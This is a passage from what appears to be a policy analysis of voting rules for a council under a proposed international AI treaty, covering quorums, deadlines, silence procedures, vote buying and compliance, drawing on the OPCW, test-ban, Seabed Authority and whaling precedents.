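Neither assumption favors yes or no votes, but they lead to different answers about whether a three-quarters rule or the Security Council's rule is harder to satisfy. Napel shows that the Shapley-Shubik index can also be derived from the second assumption, so even choosing an index involves a view about how governments behave.

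The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust in an AI treaty. Calculations of which members have a veto, and which have votes that can never change the outcome, are more reliable because they follow from the arithmetic whatever members want. Assuming ignorance about preferences also makes little sense when everyone knows which two states a halt would hurt most. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) offers a way to include such knowledge by accounting for which coalitions are feasible. For a small council, it is simpler to assume a particular alliance and recount who can block a finding.

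### Allies that vote together

If C and D in the five-state example always vote the same way, they act as one member with 35 votes, which is enough to veto a finding that needs 67.

| State | Power to prevent, all separate | Power to prevent, C and D together | Shapley-Shubik, all separate | Shapley-Shubik, C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 50% | 27% | 17% |
| B | 75% | 50% | 27% | 17% |
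| C and D | 50% each | 100% jointly | 37% in total | 50% jointly |
| E | 25% | 50% | 10% | 17% |

C and D, which have middling voting weights, can now each block a finding alone, while neither A nor B, the heaviest states, can. E now has as much power as A with a third as many votes, because C and D need the support of any two of A, B and E. A quarter of all coalitions still win, so a drafter who checked only the council's overall power to act would miss the change.

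A and B would have good reason to respond by forming their own alliance. The two blocs would then have 55 and 35 votes, each would have a veto, and E's ten votes could never affect the result. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) compares bloc-building to the game in which each player gains by acting in its own interest, but all end up worse off when everyone does.

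Hosli and colleagues used the permanent members' votes in the UN General Assembly from 1946 to 2002 to check whether alliances change their results for the Security Council. Alliances had almost no effect on the chance of reaching a decision, because the United States, Britain and France tended to vote one way and Russia and China the other. That balance could disappear in a decision about AI if the United States and China both wanted to keep training AI models.

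On the fifteen-seat council, five allies that vote together would raise the share of coalitions that reach ten votes from 15% to 31%. Coleman made the point that blocs within a body can raise or lower its power to act. This bloc makes a decision easier when it is in favour, because only five of the other ten members then have to vote yes. When it is opposed, all ten have to. A sixth member would give the bloc a veto.

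## Setting deadlines, silence rules and quorums

All of these counts apply only if the council meets and votes. States that expect to lose can sometimes avoid a vote by letting a deadline pass, or by staying away so that too few members are present. A deadline can also produce a decision that no majority voted for.

### Deadlines in two weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice search of a suspected site in another member state. Under Article IX, the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The council has 41 members, so opponents need 31 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state takes part in the decision. If both sit on the council,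 the inspection goes ahead when at least nine of the other 39 members do not vote to reject it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default. Its text, a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), gives a 51-member council 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and preparations stop unless at least 30 members vote yes. An earlier draft required only a simple majority, but China secured the higher figure. The two states involved have no vote here either. If both sit on the council, 20 of the other 49 members can block the inspection by voting no or staying away.

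The default changes once inspectors are at work.

| Decision under the test-ban treaty | Time to decide | Votes needed, out of 51 | If the council does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | 96 hours from the request | 30 to approve | No inspection |
| Continue after the progress report, due within 25 days of approval | 72 hours | 26 to stop it | Inspection continues |
| Drill for samples | 72 hours | 26 to approve | No drilling |
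| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | 72 hours | 26 to approve | Inspection ends on time |
| End early, when the inspectors recommend it | 72 hours | 34 to refuse | Inspection ends |

An inspection is therefore hard to start and hard to interrupt. Making it hard to start is easier to defend for nuclear tests because seismic and other sensors can supply evidence before anyone requests an inspection. AI testers may learn little until the developer gives them access, so the chemical weapons rule is the better model for opening an AI investigation.

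The test-ban treaty also sets deadlines for officials, which makes requests harder to delay. The Director-General must acknowledge an inspection request within two hours, inform the accused state within six and send the request to all members within 24. The accused state has 72 hours to provide an explanation, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

No real case has tested any of these deadlines. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the chemical convention took effect. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance instead. So nobody knows whether 41 delegations could get instructions from home within 12 hours. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Its organisation rehearsed an inspection in Jordan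 in 2014, but that tested the inspectors' methods and not whether governments would be willing to vote.

Both treaties also limit their short deadlines to the decision on whether to inspect. Neither sets a deadline for the council to decide, once the inspectors have reported, whether a state broke the rules. A finding that an AI threshold has been crossed corresponds to that later decision, so the drafters of an AI agreement would need to add a deadline for it.

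### When silence counts as agreement

A *silence procedure* saves time by avoiding a meeting. An official circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the proposal passes if nobody objects in writing before then. Diplomats call objecting "breaking silence".

NATO, which decides by consensus, often uses the silence procedure, and any ally can break silence. In February 2003 its secretary general, George Robertson, circulated a proposal to plan the defence of Turkey in case of a war in Iraq. France and Belgium broke silence on 10 February, with German support. The procedure exposed the disagreement quickly, but to get past it the allies had to move the decision to another committee, where France had no seat. They approved the planning there on 16 February, after Belgium and Germany had dropped their objections.

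The UN General Assembly adopted a silence procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic prevented it from meeting normally. Its president could circulate a draft for at least 72 hours, and it passed unless a member objected. The Assembly passed a resolution on global solidarity against the virus this way on 2 April. A rival Russian draft failed because several governments objected. In June, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India objected to a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary because a phrase in it resembled a Chinese slogan. Members then reworded the phrase.

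The UN General Assembly normally decides by a simple or two-thirds majority. While it could not hold votes, it used a silence procedure that temporarily let any one of its 193 members block a draft by objecting. An AI treaty that used silence to speed up findings would give the accused state the same power, unless the treaty excluded that state's objection or provided for a vote after an objection.

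Silence can bind states to a whole treaty. Article 5 of the 1994 seabed agreement (Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994) provided that some signatories would become bound 12 months after its adoption unless they objected in writing. These states had already ratified the underlying convention and had chosen this procedure when they signed, so their silence was better evidence of consent than silence from a state that had missed an email.

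Smaller delegations are more likely to miss a short deadline. A mission with three diplomats may cover dozens of committees, and it may have to wait for a distant ministry to find someone who understands the subject. A 72-hour period that begins on a Friday evening in New York includes only one working day there. Small states often cannot attend meetings either. In July 2026, 33 of the 36 council members attended the International Seabed Authority's session in Jamaica, but only 85 of its more than 170 member states attended the Assembly (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*, 2026). The council also called for donations to help developing countries take part.

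The voting rule determines which side benefits from these absences. A government that has not read the proposal helps to pass it under a silence procedure, but helps to defeat it under a rule that requires a majority of all members. An AI treaty could require every council member to keep an authorised delegate on call, and pay for this where necessary.

For AI, a silence rule would suit routine changes such as replacing an outdated test. It could also speed up uncontested findings if the treaty required several objections to force a vote, so that the accused state could not delay a finding alone. On the fifteen-seat council, a tester's report might become a finding after 72 hours unless five members objected, in which case the council would have to vote within a week.

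### Approval by lapse of time

Plans are harder to block at the Seabed Authority than under a silence procedure, because one objection is not enough to stop them. A company or state that wants to explore or mine the seabed submits a work plan to the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts. If the commission recommends approval, the council normally has 60 days to decide. If it makes no decision in that time, the plan counts as approved.

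The council can reject a recommended plan in time only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two members of a four-member chamber can therefore save a plan that the other 34 council members want to reject, because a 2–2 split is not a majority.

This default applies only if the commission recommends approval. If it recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the council must approve the plan by an ordinary vote, and inaction leaves it unapproved. The commission votes by simple majority, so a narrow majority of experts can decide whether delay in the council helps the applicant or its opponents. An AI treaty with a similar rule would give its testers the same power.

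The council can also extend the 60-day deadline, which weakens it. The council usually decides on plans itself, as it did in July 2024 when it approved an Indian exploration plan (International Seabed Authority, 2024). It is unclear whether any plan has ever passed because the deadline expired, so this rule too has little practical evidence behind it.

### What followed Nauru's deadline

Governments have invoked another of the Seabed Authority's deadlines but still disagree about what it means. The Authority has rules for exploration but not for commercial mining. Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining permit can request mining rules, and the council must then adopt them within two years. If the council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application.

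Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors the mining company Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., made the request in June 2021. The two years ended on 9 July 2023 with no rules adopted.

The council had prepared for this in March 2023, when it interpreted the clause. It decided that it would have to consider an application but could choose whether to approve it provisionally (International Seabed Authority, 2023), which is a surprising reading of "shall". The council also stressed that the commission did not have to recommend approval, and without a recommendation the 60-day rule would not apply. Members still disagreed about whether they could postpone an application and what would happen between provisional approval and a contract.

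In July 2023 the International Seabed Authority (2023) acknowledged that the deadline had passed and postponed agreeing on an interpretation. In a companion decision, the International Seabed Authority (2023) noted that nobody had yet applied under the clause, and the council said it intended to adopt rules in 2025. The council's chairman called this "an indicative target", according to Free Malaysia Today's *ISA members agree to 2-year deep sea mining roadmap* (2023), and the council missed it too.

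In July 2026 the council was still negotiating the rules, and 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. According to Terra Daily, NORI's Canadian parent, The Metals Company, had hoped for the Authority's first mining licence, but in 2025 it applied instead to the United States, which is not a member of the Authority. The company expects an American decision by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

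The application to Washington started another dispute. The council asked its commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and NORI sued the Authority over the procedure in June 2026 (Terra Daily, *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*). On 18 July a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered provisional measures. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls them the first judicial guidance on how the Authority should use its discretion while the case continues. The council still extended NORI's exploration contract that month. It gave the commission until the end of the 2027 session to provide the contractors with relevant information, so the investigation could last at least two years.

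Nauru's request put the subject at the top of the agenda, but it did not produce rules or a mining permit. The body that missed the deadline also decided what effect missing it would have. An AI treaty should specify a consequence that takes effect without a further decision, such as a halt that begins at midnight on a certain day, as the snapback's sanctions did. It should also specify whether an investigation continues while a developer challenges it in court. Even then, a developer might do as The Metals Company did and look for a government outside the treaty.

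### How absent members can stop a vote

As with the emergency change, six members of the fifteen-seat council can stop a finding by staying away, because the quorum is ten. If they attended and voted no, they would lose 9–6.

The table gives the smallest number of opponents who can stop a finding under each rule if all other members attend and vote yes. The last column assumes that attendance just meets the quorum, where there is one, and that nobody present abstains.

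| Rule on the fifteen-seat council | Opponents needed if they vote no | Opponents needed if they stay away | Fewest yes votes that can pass a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast, quorum of 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast, quorum of 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Majority of votes cast, quorum of 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast, quorum of 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Majority of all members, no quorum | 8 | 8 | 8 |
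| Two-thirds of all members, no quorum | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Comparing the quorum with the number of votes a finding needs can reveal this problem in any draft. Suppose a council has *n* members, a finding needs *m* votes when all of them vote, and the quorum is *q*. Opponents need *n* − *m* + 1 members to block the finding by voting no, and *n* − *q* + 1 to block it by staying away. Staying away takes fewer members whenever *q* is larger than *m*. In the fifteen-seat draft, where *q* is 10 and *m* is 8, it takes six members instead of eight.

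Texas legislators have used this tactic under a two-thirds quorum. In August 2025 more than 50 Democrats left the state to stop the 150-member House from voting on a new electoral map. They returned after about two weeks, and the House passed the map. The delay did the majority little harm, but a delay of that length on an AI council would use up almost half of a 30-day emergency change.

A boycott can also backfire badly. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began to boycott the UN Security Council in a dispute over who should represent China. The Council needed seven votes out of eleven but had no separate quorum, so it could still act without the Soviet Union. On 27 June exactly seven members voted to recommend military help for South Korea, and the Soviet Union was not there to veto it.

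Under the test-ban treaty, the conference of all members has a quorum of one half and decides most matters of substance by two-thirds of those "present and voting", so about a third of the members could pass a decision if only half attend. The 51-member council needs two-thirds of "all its members", or 34 votes, for most such matters. A fixed number suits a small council because a member gains no extra blocking power by leaving the meeting.

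When a majority is calculated from all members, it becomes harder to reach if some of them cannot vote. Under the test-ban treaty, a state that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote. If an AI treaty copied this rule and two of the fifteen council members were in arrears, a finding would need ten votes from the remaining thirteen, and four opponents could block it instead of six. Drafters should remove suspended members from the total before calculating the majority.

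An accused state that cannot vote causes a similar problem with the quorum. If it counts towards the quorum, it can help to stop the meeting by walking out. If it does not count but the quorum stays at ten, five of the other fourteen members can stop the meeting by staying away. If the quorum were lowered to eight, seven of the fourteen would have to stay away to stop it.

Members can also delay a decision by arguing about which rule applies. Under the test-ban treaty, if members disagree about whether a question is procedural, they treat it as substantive. According to an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website, this stops a simple majority from avoiding the two-thirds rule by calling a question procedural. The treaty's conference can put off a vote for only 24 hours to seek consensus, whereas the Seabed Authority's council can defer one whenever efforts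 to reach consensus do not appear to be exhausted. The fifteen-seat draft already has the 24-hour limit.

### Provisional halts and the pace of AI

*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), notes that the model, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks. All four releases would fit within the Seabed Authority's 60-day period or the WTO's 60 days for adopting a panel report. A vote within 96 hours could keep pace with these releases, but only if members already had a test report, and the British institute's report took 18 days.

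A *provisional halt* would stop training while the council examines the evidence. The treaty must specify whether the halt lapses or persists if the council does not vote. On a council of fifteen with a quorum of ten and a simple majority, this choice determines which minority can win by staying away. If the halt lapses after 30 days, six opponents can end it by staying away until then. If it persists until a majority votes to lift it, six supporters can keep it in place even if the other nine members want it lifted. Lowering the quorum to eight stops both tactics, because the other nine can still meet and vote.

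Other treaties limit how long temporary measures can last. Under the test-ban treaty, temporary replacements for a broken monitoring station last up to a year, and the council and the states affected can renew them for another year. States could apply the 1994 seabed agreement provisionally before it took effect, but not beyond November 1998 unless enough of the main seabed investors had joined. These limits protect states from a temporary measure that nobody formally ends. But a halt that ends on a fixed date also gives the accused state a reason to stall, particularly if its developer controls when testers get access.

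An AI treaty could reduce a developer's incentive to delay testers' access by pausing the countdown to a halt's expiry while they wait. Suppose an independent report starts a 30-day halt, which needs eight votes to extend. If the developer refuses access for ten days, the halt lasts ten days longer.

The treaty would also have to cover new versions of the same system. If a finding names one model, its developer could release a slightly different one before the vote and argue that the tests no longer apply. At the pace of model releases in late 2026, the council might never finish a case. A finding should cover any successor at least as capable, unless independent tests show that it is below the trigger.

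## Guarding the vote against purchase

A state that cannot delay a vote may try to buy enough votes to win it. A *side payment* is anything of value, such as aid, a loan or a trade concession, that a state receives in connection with its vote, openly or secretly. A threat to withdraw one of these can serve the same purpose. The voting rule affects the price because it determines how many governments a buyer has to win over.

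### How many votes a buyer needs

The accused state may want to buy votes against a finding, and a rival may want to buy votes for it. The table assumes that all fifteen council members vote.

| Rule on the fifteen-seat council | Votes that stop a finding | Votes that secure a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 8 |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 10 |
| Three-quarters, rounded up to twelve | 4 | 12 |
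| Consensus | 1 | 15 |
| Reverse consensus | 15 | 1 |

The number of votes needed to make a finding and the number needed to block one add up to 16 under every rule, so a treaty that makes a finding harder to buy also makes it easier to block. An accused state that can vote needs one fewer from others to block a finding, so it needs five under a two-thirds rule and none under consensus. Under reverse consensus it would need all fourteen other votes, including its accuser's, which it is unlikely to be able to buy.

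A buyer can also pay six members to stay away, which breaks the quorum. A government can explain a missed meeting more easily than a vote against a convincing test report.

### When a rival can outbid the buyer

The number of votes needed to win determines the price of buying a decision only if there is one buyer. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, modelled a contest between two buyers in which one makes its offers first and the other then has a last chance to win voters back. They found that the first buyer often spends less by buying more votes than it needs.

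Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, give an example in which one buyer makes offers to seven nearly neutral legislators, and an opponent would then pay up to 60 to win. If the first buyer pays only four legislators, the opponent needs to win back just one, so each of the four must get 61, or 244 in total. If the first buyer pays all seven, the opponent has to win back four, so offers of 15 or 16 each are enough and the total falls to 109.

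The same reasoning applies to the fifteen-seat council. Suppose the members are indifferent to the outcome, and a rival that bids last would pay up to 100 for a finding. If *b* votes can stop the finding and the accused state pays *n* members, the rival has to win back *n* − *b* + 1 of them. The accused state must therefore pay each of the *n* members 100 / (*n* − *b* + 1).

| Rule | Cost of buying the fewest votes that stop a finding | Cost of buying all fifteen |
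|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 800 | 188 |
| Two-thirds | 600 | 150 |
| Twelve votes | 400 | 125 |
| Consensus | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse consensus | 1,500 | 1,500 |

To block a finding under a simple majority, the accused state must secure eight times as many votes as under consensus, but this costs less than twice as much if it spreads its money over the whole council. Of these rules, only reverse consensus makes blocking a finding really expensive.

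Buying a bare majority is sometimes cheaper than buying everyone. If the seven legislators strongly dislike the buyer's proposal and the opponent will pay only 12, the buyer spends least by buying four votes. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) also corrected one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for when it is best to buy a bare majority.

Fehrler and Schneider tested the theory on 162 students, who played the buyers while a computer played the legislators. The students did buy more than bare majorities, and they mostly adjusted the number of bribes in the predicted direction. But the average number differed significantly from the theory's predictions, and in the most expensive case that was still worth winning, about a third of the first buyers offered nothing. Governments might also offer nothing when buying the vote looks expensive.

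### Offers that cost almost nothing

A buyer can pay even less by promising large sums that it never has to pay. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, imagines three neighbours who own a green area and would each lose by selling it cheaply to a developer. A sale needs two votes. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. If all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer pays only three pennies.

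Each neighbour is then better off voting yes. If the vote is not decisive, the neighbour gains a penny, and if it is decisive, the developer covers the neighbour's whole loss. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies.

An accused state could make the same offer to governments that privately accept the test report. Under a two-thirds rule, six votes block a finding. If seven or more members accept the offer, no single vote is decisive, and the accused state owes each of them only the small favour. This works for a council of any size, as long as the accused state needs fewer than all the votes. Under reverse consensus it needs every vote, so each vote is decisive and the state has to compensate every member in full.

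The trick depends on strong assumptions. Members must believe a complicated promise and be unable to make binding agreements with each other, the buyer must see how they vote, and there must be only one buyer. Rivalry between the United States and China might therefore protect the council when a finding would halt frontier training in only one of them. If the finding would halt it everywhere, both might want to block the finding, and nobody with comparable resources would bid against them.

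Dal Bó finds that a buyer limited to a plain offer, such as a fixed sum for each no vote, must fully compensate every member whose vote it needs. Under a two-thirds rule, an accused state would have to compensate six members, or five if it casts a vote itself.

*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* applies similar logic to the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who bribed jurors. According to the paper, Hoffa apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury, which made each vote seem less important and therefore cheaper. So a lopsided result, such as fourteen votes to one, doesn't prove that the voters were honest.

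### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

The ten elected members of the UN Security Council serve for two years and cannot be re-elected immediately, so researchers can check whether a country receives more aid while it holds a seat. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) tested this on American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They compared each country with itself over time and allowed for worldwide and regional trends.

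A country's American aid was on average 59% higher, or about $16 million a year more, while it sat on the Council. The estimate is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Aid from UN agencies was 8% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pattern of aid is more convincing evidence of vote buying than the average increase. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Council. In the quietest years members got essentially no extra American aid, and in the busiest they got almost 170% more, or about $45 million. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council and fell back soon after its term ended. In busy years, members also got 63% more from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which has always had an American head.

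The 170% figure depends heavily on how the researchers treated countries that received no aid. When they left out the years without aid, the increase in busy years was about 40%, which was still statistically significant.

In 2009, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found a similar pattern at the World Bank and the IMF. In data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, temporary Council members received more World Bank projects than other countries, though not larger loans. They were also more likely to have an IMF programme. In a later study of 314 IMF arrangements, the same researchers found that loans to Council members had about 30% fewer conditions.

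Extra aid to Security Council members does not prove that anyone bought their votes. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, points out that donors could be rewarding a country's prominence instead, and that Security Council votes are usually unanimous. Members receive more aid in the Council's busy years than in its quiet ones, which fits vote buying, but they are also more prominent in busy years. Kuziemko and Werker acknowledge that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid.

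A newer study, *The Dirty-Work Hypothesis* by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, examines how Council members actually voted, using a new dataset covering 1946 to 2015. American allies received more direct aid when they voted with the United States, while less friendly countries that did so received IMF loans instead. The researchers argue that a government rewards friends openly but uses an international organisation to hide favours that its own public would dislike. An AI treaty that banned only direct payments would miss payments made through a lender such as the IMF.

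These findings also raise a doubt about the Shapley-Shubik index, which assigns elected members so little power that their votes should hardly be worth buying. The United States may have been paying for the legitimacy of a large majority as well as the nine votes it needed.

Governments can use money as a punishment too. In November 1990 Yemen, then a temporary member of the UN Security Council, voted against authorising force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and the United States cut its aid. The resolution had already passed with twelve votes, so the cut could not change the result, but it showed other governments that they could lose aid by voting no.

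American law openly links aid to UN votes. Since 1985, according to *Democracy and Multilateralism* (Carter and Stone 2014), it has required the State Department to identify important votes and aid to reflect how countries voted on them.

A state can also spend money to get a seat. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that countries that give more aid are more likely to win election to the Council. A state friendly to the leading developers might likewise win an elected seat on an AI council before any case began.

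### Aid and votes on whaling

The International Whaling Commission is a better test, because its members have voted on the same dispute for decades and major donors have taken opposite sides. Japan wants to allow commercial whaling, while the United States, Britain and France oppose it. Every member has one vote, and many members have no whaling industry. Mongolia and Mali, which both voted with Japan, are landlocked.

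Dippel compared the voting records from 1991 to 2006 with aid from all four donors. After a country joined the pro-whaling side, its Japanese aid rose by about $9 per person in the first year and another $9 in the second, then stayed at the higher level. For a country the size of Dominica, with about 70,000 people, $18 per person comes to only $1.3 million a year. Small Caribbean islands account for much of the result.

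Aid from the other three donors fell by about $19 per person, but the decline had begun before the countries changed sides. Some governments may have turned to Japan because their older donors were already withdrawing. Dippel found some evidence that these donors also cut aid as punishment, beyond the earlier trend, but the evidence that Japan rewarded its supporters is clearer.

Jonathan Strand and John Tuman had earlier examined Japanese aid and whaling votes, but Dippel could not reproduce the results of a 2009 version of their work after allowing for lasting differences between recipients. Strand and Tuman also covered only Japanese aid, so they could not check whether anti-whaling donors behaved differently.

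Japan denies buying votes on whaling, and in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002) its alternate commissioner, Masayuki Komatsu, argues that anti-whaling India received 187 times as much Japanese aid as pro-whaling St Vincent and the Grenadines. But India had roughly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received about fifty times as much per person. Inter Press Service reported that an Australian broadcaster had attributed to Komatsu remarks about aid as a diplomatic tool, which Japan's Fisheries Agency said were untrue.

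Other evidence comes from the people involved. Dominica's fisheries minister, Atherton Martin, resigned in 2000 and accused Japan of "international extortion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. Both governments rejected the charge. Ten years later, *Sunday Times* reporters posed as agents of a Swiss billionaire who wanted anti-whaling votes. They secretly filmed officials from six countries negotiating for bribes, according to Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010). The film showed that officials would discuss selling their votes, but it did not show that Japan had bought a particular vote.

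The International Whaling Commission's voting rule limited what Japan's side could achieve. Japan's side never came close to the two-thirds majority it needed to end the ban on commercial whaling, but in 2006 it had enough votes to pass a declaration that needed only a simple majority. Letting a simple majority lift an AI halt would help to correct false alarms, but it would also make it cheaper to buy enough votes to end the halt.

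Whaling matters little to most of the governments that vote on it, so their votes may be unusually cheap to buy. A government that feared a dangerous AI system would presumably ask for much more in exchange for its vote.

### Open compensation

Not every payment connected with a treaty is a bribe. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, uses contributions from richer countries to pay the agreed extra costs that developing countries face in giving up ozone-damaging chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. Both soon did.

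The fund helped persuade governments to join, but it differs from a purchased vote because it is public, covers a class of countries rather than chosen friends, and pays for compliance. A country does not lose its money for voting against a proposal. The American law on UN votes is a harder case because it is public but ties aid to voting. For an AI treaty, the better test is whether a government would receive the same payment however it voted.

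An AI fund could not fully copy the Montreal Protocol's fund, because some of the losses would fall in the richest countries. Smaller states are unlikely to compensate American developers for a lost year of training, but the fund could support them for their own losses, such as a cancelled data centre or delayed access to a useful model. The leading developer states could pay into the fund when they joined, before anyone knew which system the council would have to judge.

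### What states could offer in an AI case

No government has yet had the chance to vote on an AI finding, so we can only infer what one might be offered for its vote. The aid studies suggest that buyers pay for votes with whatever they already control, and the leading AI developer states control several things that other countries want.

- **Chips:** The United States could approve or delay exports of advanced chips. A licence that needs renewal would be especially useful to a buyer, because the seller of the vote could lose it later.
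- **Access to models:** A developer could give a government early access to its best system, perhaps for cyber defence. This would cost the developer little compared with a halt.
- **Investment:** A company could promise a data centre or a research laboratory. A treaty that restricted only payments by governments would not cover it.
- **Security guarantees:** A military power could strengthen or weaken its commitment to an ally without mentioning the vote at all.

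Buying votes could be cheap for a leading developer state. If each vote cost $45 million, the extra American aid that a Security Council member received in busy years, five votes would cost $225 million. This is only a rough guide, because the aid may not have changed any votes and AI findings would have higher stakes.

A rival could use the same means to buy a false finding that the threshold has been crossed. This would probably be easier when the test report is ambiguous, because governments could then give respectable reasons for either vote.

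### Choosing among the remedies

A secret ballot prevents a buyer from checking who kept a bargain, but it also prevents citizens and other governments from checking how members voted. Dal Bó's model shows when secrecy is worthwhile. Suppose each of three committee members loses 10 if a bad proposal passes and 2 if voters at home punish that member for supporting it. With public votes, the buyer can offer more for decisive votes and end up spending only 6, enough to cover the punishment of all three. With secret votes, the buyer can reward only the outcome. Voters then blame every member if the proposal passes, so the buyer has to pay two members 12 each, 24 in total.

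If the punishment at home is 30 instead of 2, buying the committee costs 80 whether the vote is public or secret. Public voting is then better, because citizens can remove the members who took bribes. Secret voting therefore suits a body whose members care about the result but face little pressure at home.

Many governments on an AI council might be in that position, since few voters follow technical votes at international bodies. A side payment could even be popular at home. A new data centre, for example, would reward a whole constituency, and Dal Bó notes that publicity offers little protection in such cases.

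But secrecy can also help the buyer. Japan proposed secret ballots at every whaling meeting from 2001 to 2006. Dippel suggests that secrecy would have made votes harder to monitor, but could also have lowered the price of buying them by shielding governments from citizens who opposed whaling. On a council of fifteen, the total may reveal how everyone voted, as a unanimous rejection of a finding would.

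A government also cannot keep its vote secret if it must publish reasons that justify the vote in light of the test report. As a compromise, independent testers could vote secretly on what the evidence shows, and governments could then vote publicly and explain any departure from the testers' conclusion. The testers would also need protection from bribery, but they would have no foreign aid or military alliance to lose.

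Rotation alone would not stop vote buying, since American aid to a country rose in the year it won a Security Council seat. Drawing seats by lot would make early purchases much less efficient. If the ten elected seats were filled by lot from a pool of 100 states, a buyer would have to pay fifty states in advance to expect five friendly members. If the draw took place only after a test report arrived, the buyer would have to wait for the draw or waste most of its money on states that were not drawn.

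Some of the states chosen by lot might lack people who understand the report, and training a delegate for every state in the pool would be expensive. The draw would also not change the five permanent members, and a buyer could still approach the other ten once it knew who they were. A short deadline would make new deals harder to arrange, but it would help less against threats to end existing deals.

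Enlarging the council raises the number of votes a buyer needs. With 35 members and a two-thirds rule, blocking a finding would take twelve votes instead of six. But the nearly free bribes Dal Bó describes work on a council of any size, and adding small, poor states might add votes that are cheap to buy. The Whaling Commission grew from 40 members to 70 between 1991 and 2006, partly because new members joined the two opposing sides. An AI treaty should not let a state vote on a case that began before the state joined.

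Dal Bó also considers letting members change the voting rule after they have heard the buyer's offers. An AI treaty could let a set number of members decide, by secret ballot, that a finding will stand unless every member rejects it. If one member could demand this, the accused state would have to compensate all fifteen to block the finding, but a lone rival could also impose a halt. If five members had to demand it, the accused state would have to compensate eleven. The five-member requirement protects the council better than an ordinary two-thirds rule, although five hostile governments could misuse it.

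Compensation agreed in advance would weaken threats in particular. If the treaty guaranteed each member a certain supply of chips and access to models throughout a case, a government could vote for a finding without fearing an immediate cut. The guarantee would need physical backing, such as chips already in the country, because a supplier could otherwise break its promise during the vote. The treaty could also require members to publish any new aid, investment or export licences involving a council member while a case was open, including offers made by developers or through international lenders. Publication would not reveal a private promise to pay a year later, but it would make the easiest and quickest deals harder to hide.

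## Checking whether outvoted states would comply

Even an honest vote achieves little if the losing states ignore it, as Russia and China have ignored the return of UN sanctions on Iran. No outside power can make the United States or China halt a training run. A drafter who wants majority voting therefore has to ask whether an outvoted government would gain more by complying than by refusing.

### When complying is worth it

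Maggi and Morelli (2003) model an outvoted state's choice of whether to comply in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. Member states face a long series of yes-or-no decisions about joint action, which works only if every member takes part. Each time, some governments would gain from the action and others would lose. They vote, and then each decides whether to take part. If an outvoted government refuses, cooperation ends for good.

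Majority rule lasts only if an outvoted government's loss from taking part is no greater than the value it places on future cooperation:

loss from complying now ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × average gain per future decision.

Here δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a government values the next decision compared with the current one. It is low if the government is impatient, may soon lose power or rarely needs the organisation.

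Suppose three states vote on proposals. Each is equally likely to favor or oppose any proposal, and it gains 4 when one it favors passes and loses 4 when one it opposes passes. A state gains 1 per decision on average if two votes are enough, but only 0.5 if all three must agree, because fewer useful proposals pass.

| δ | Value of future cooperation if two votes are enough | Loss from complying now | What an outvoted state does |
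|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 4 | Complies |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | Just complies |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 4 | Refuses |

With δ at 0.7, majority rule would break down the first time a decision went against an outvoted state's interest. Unanimity is then the best rule available, because it never requires a government to act against its own interest.

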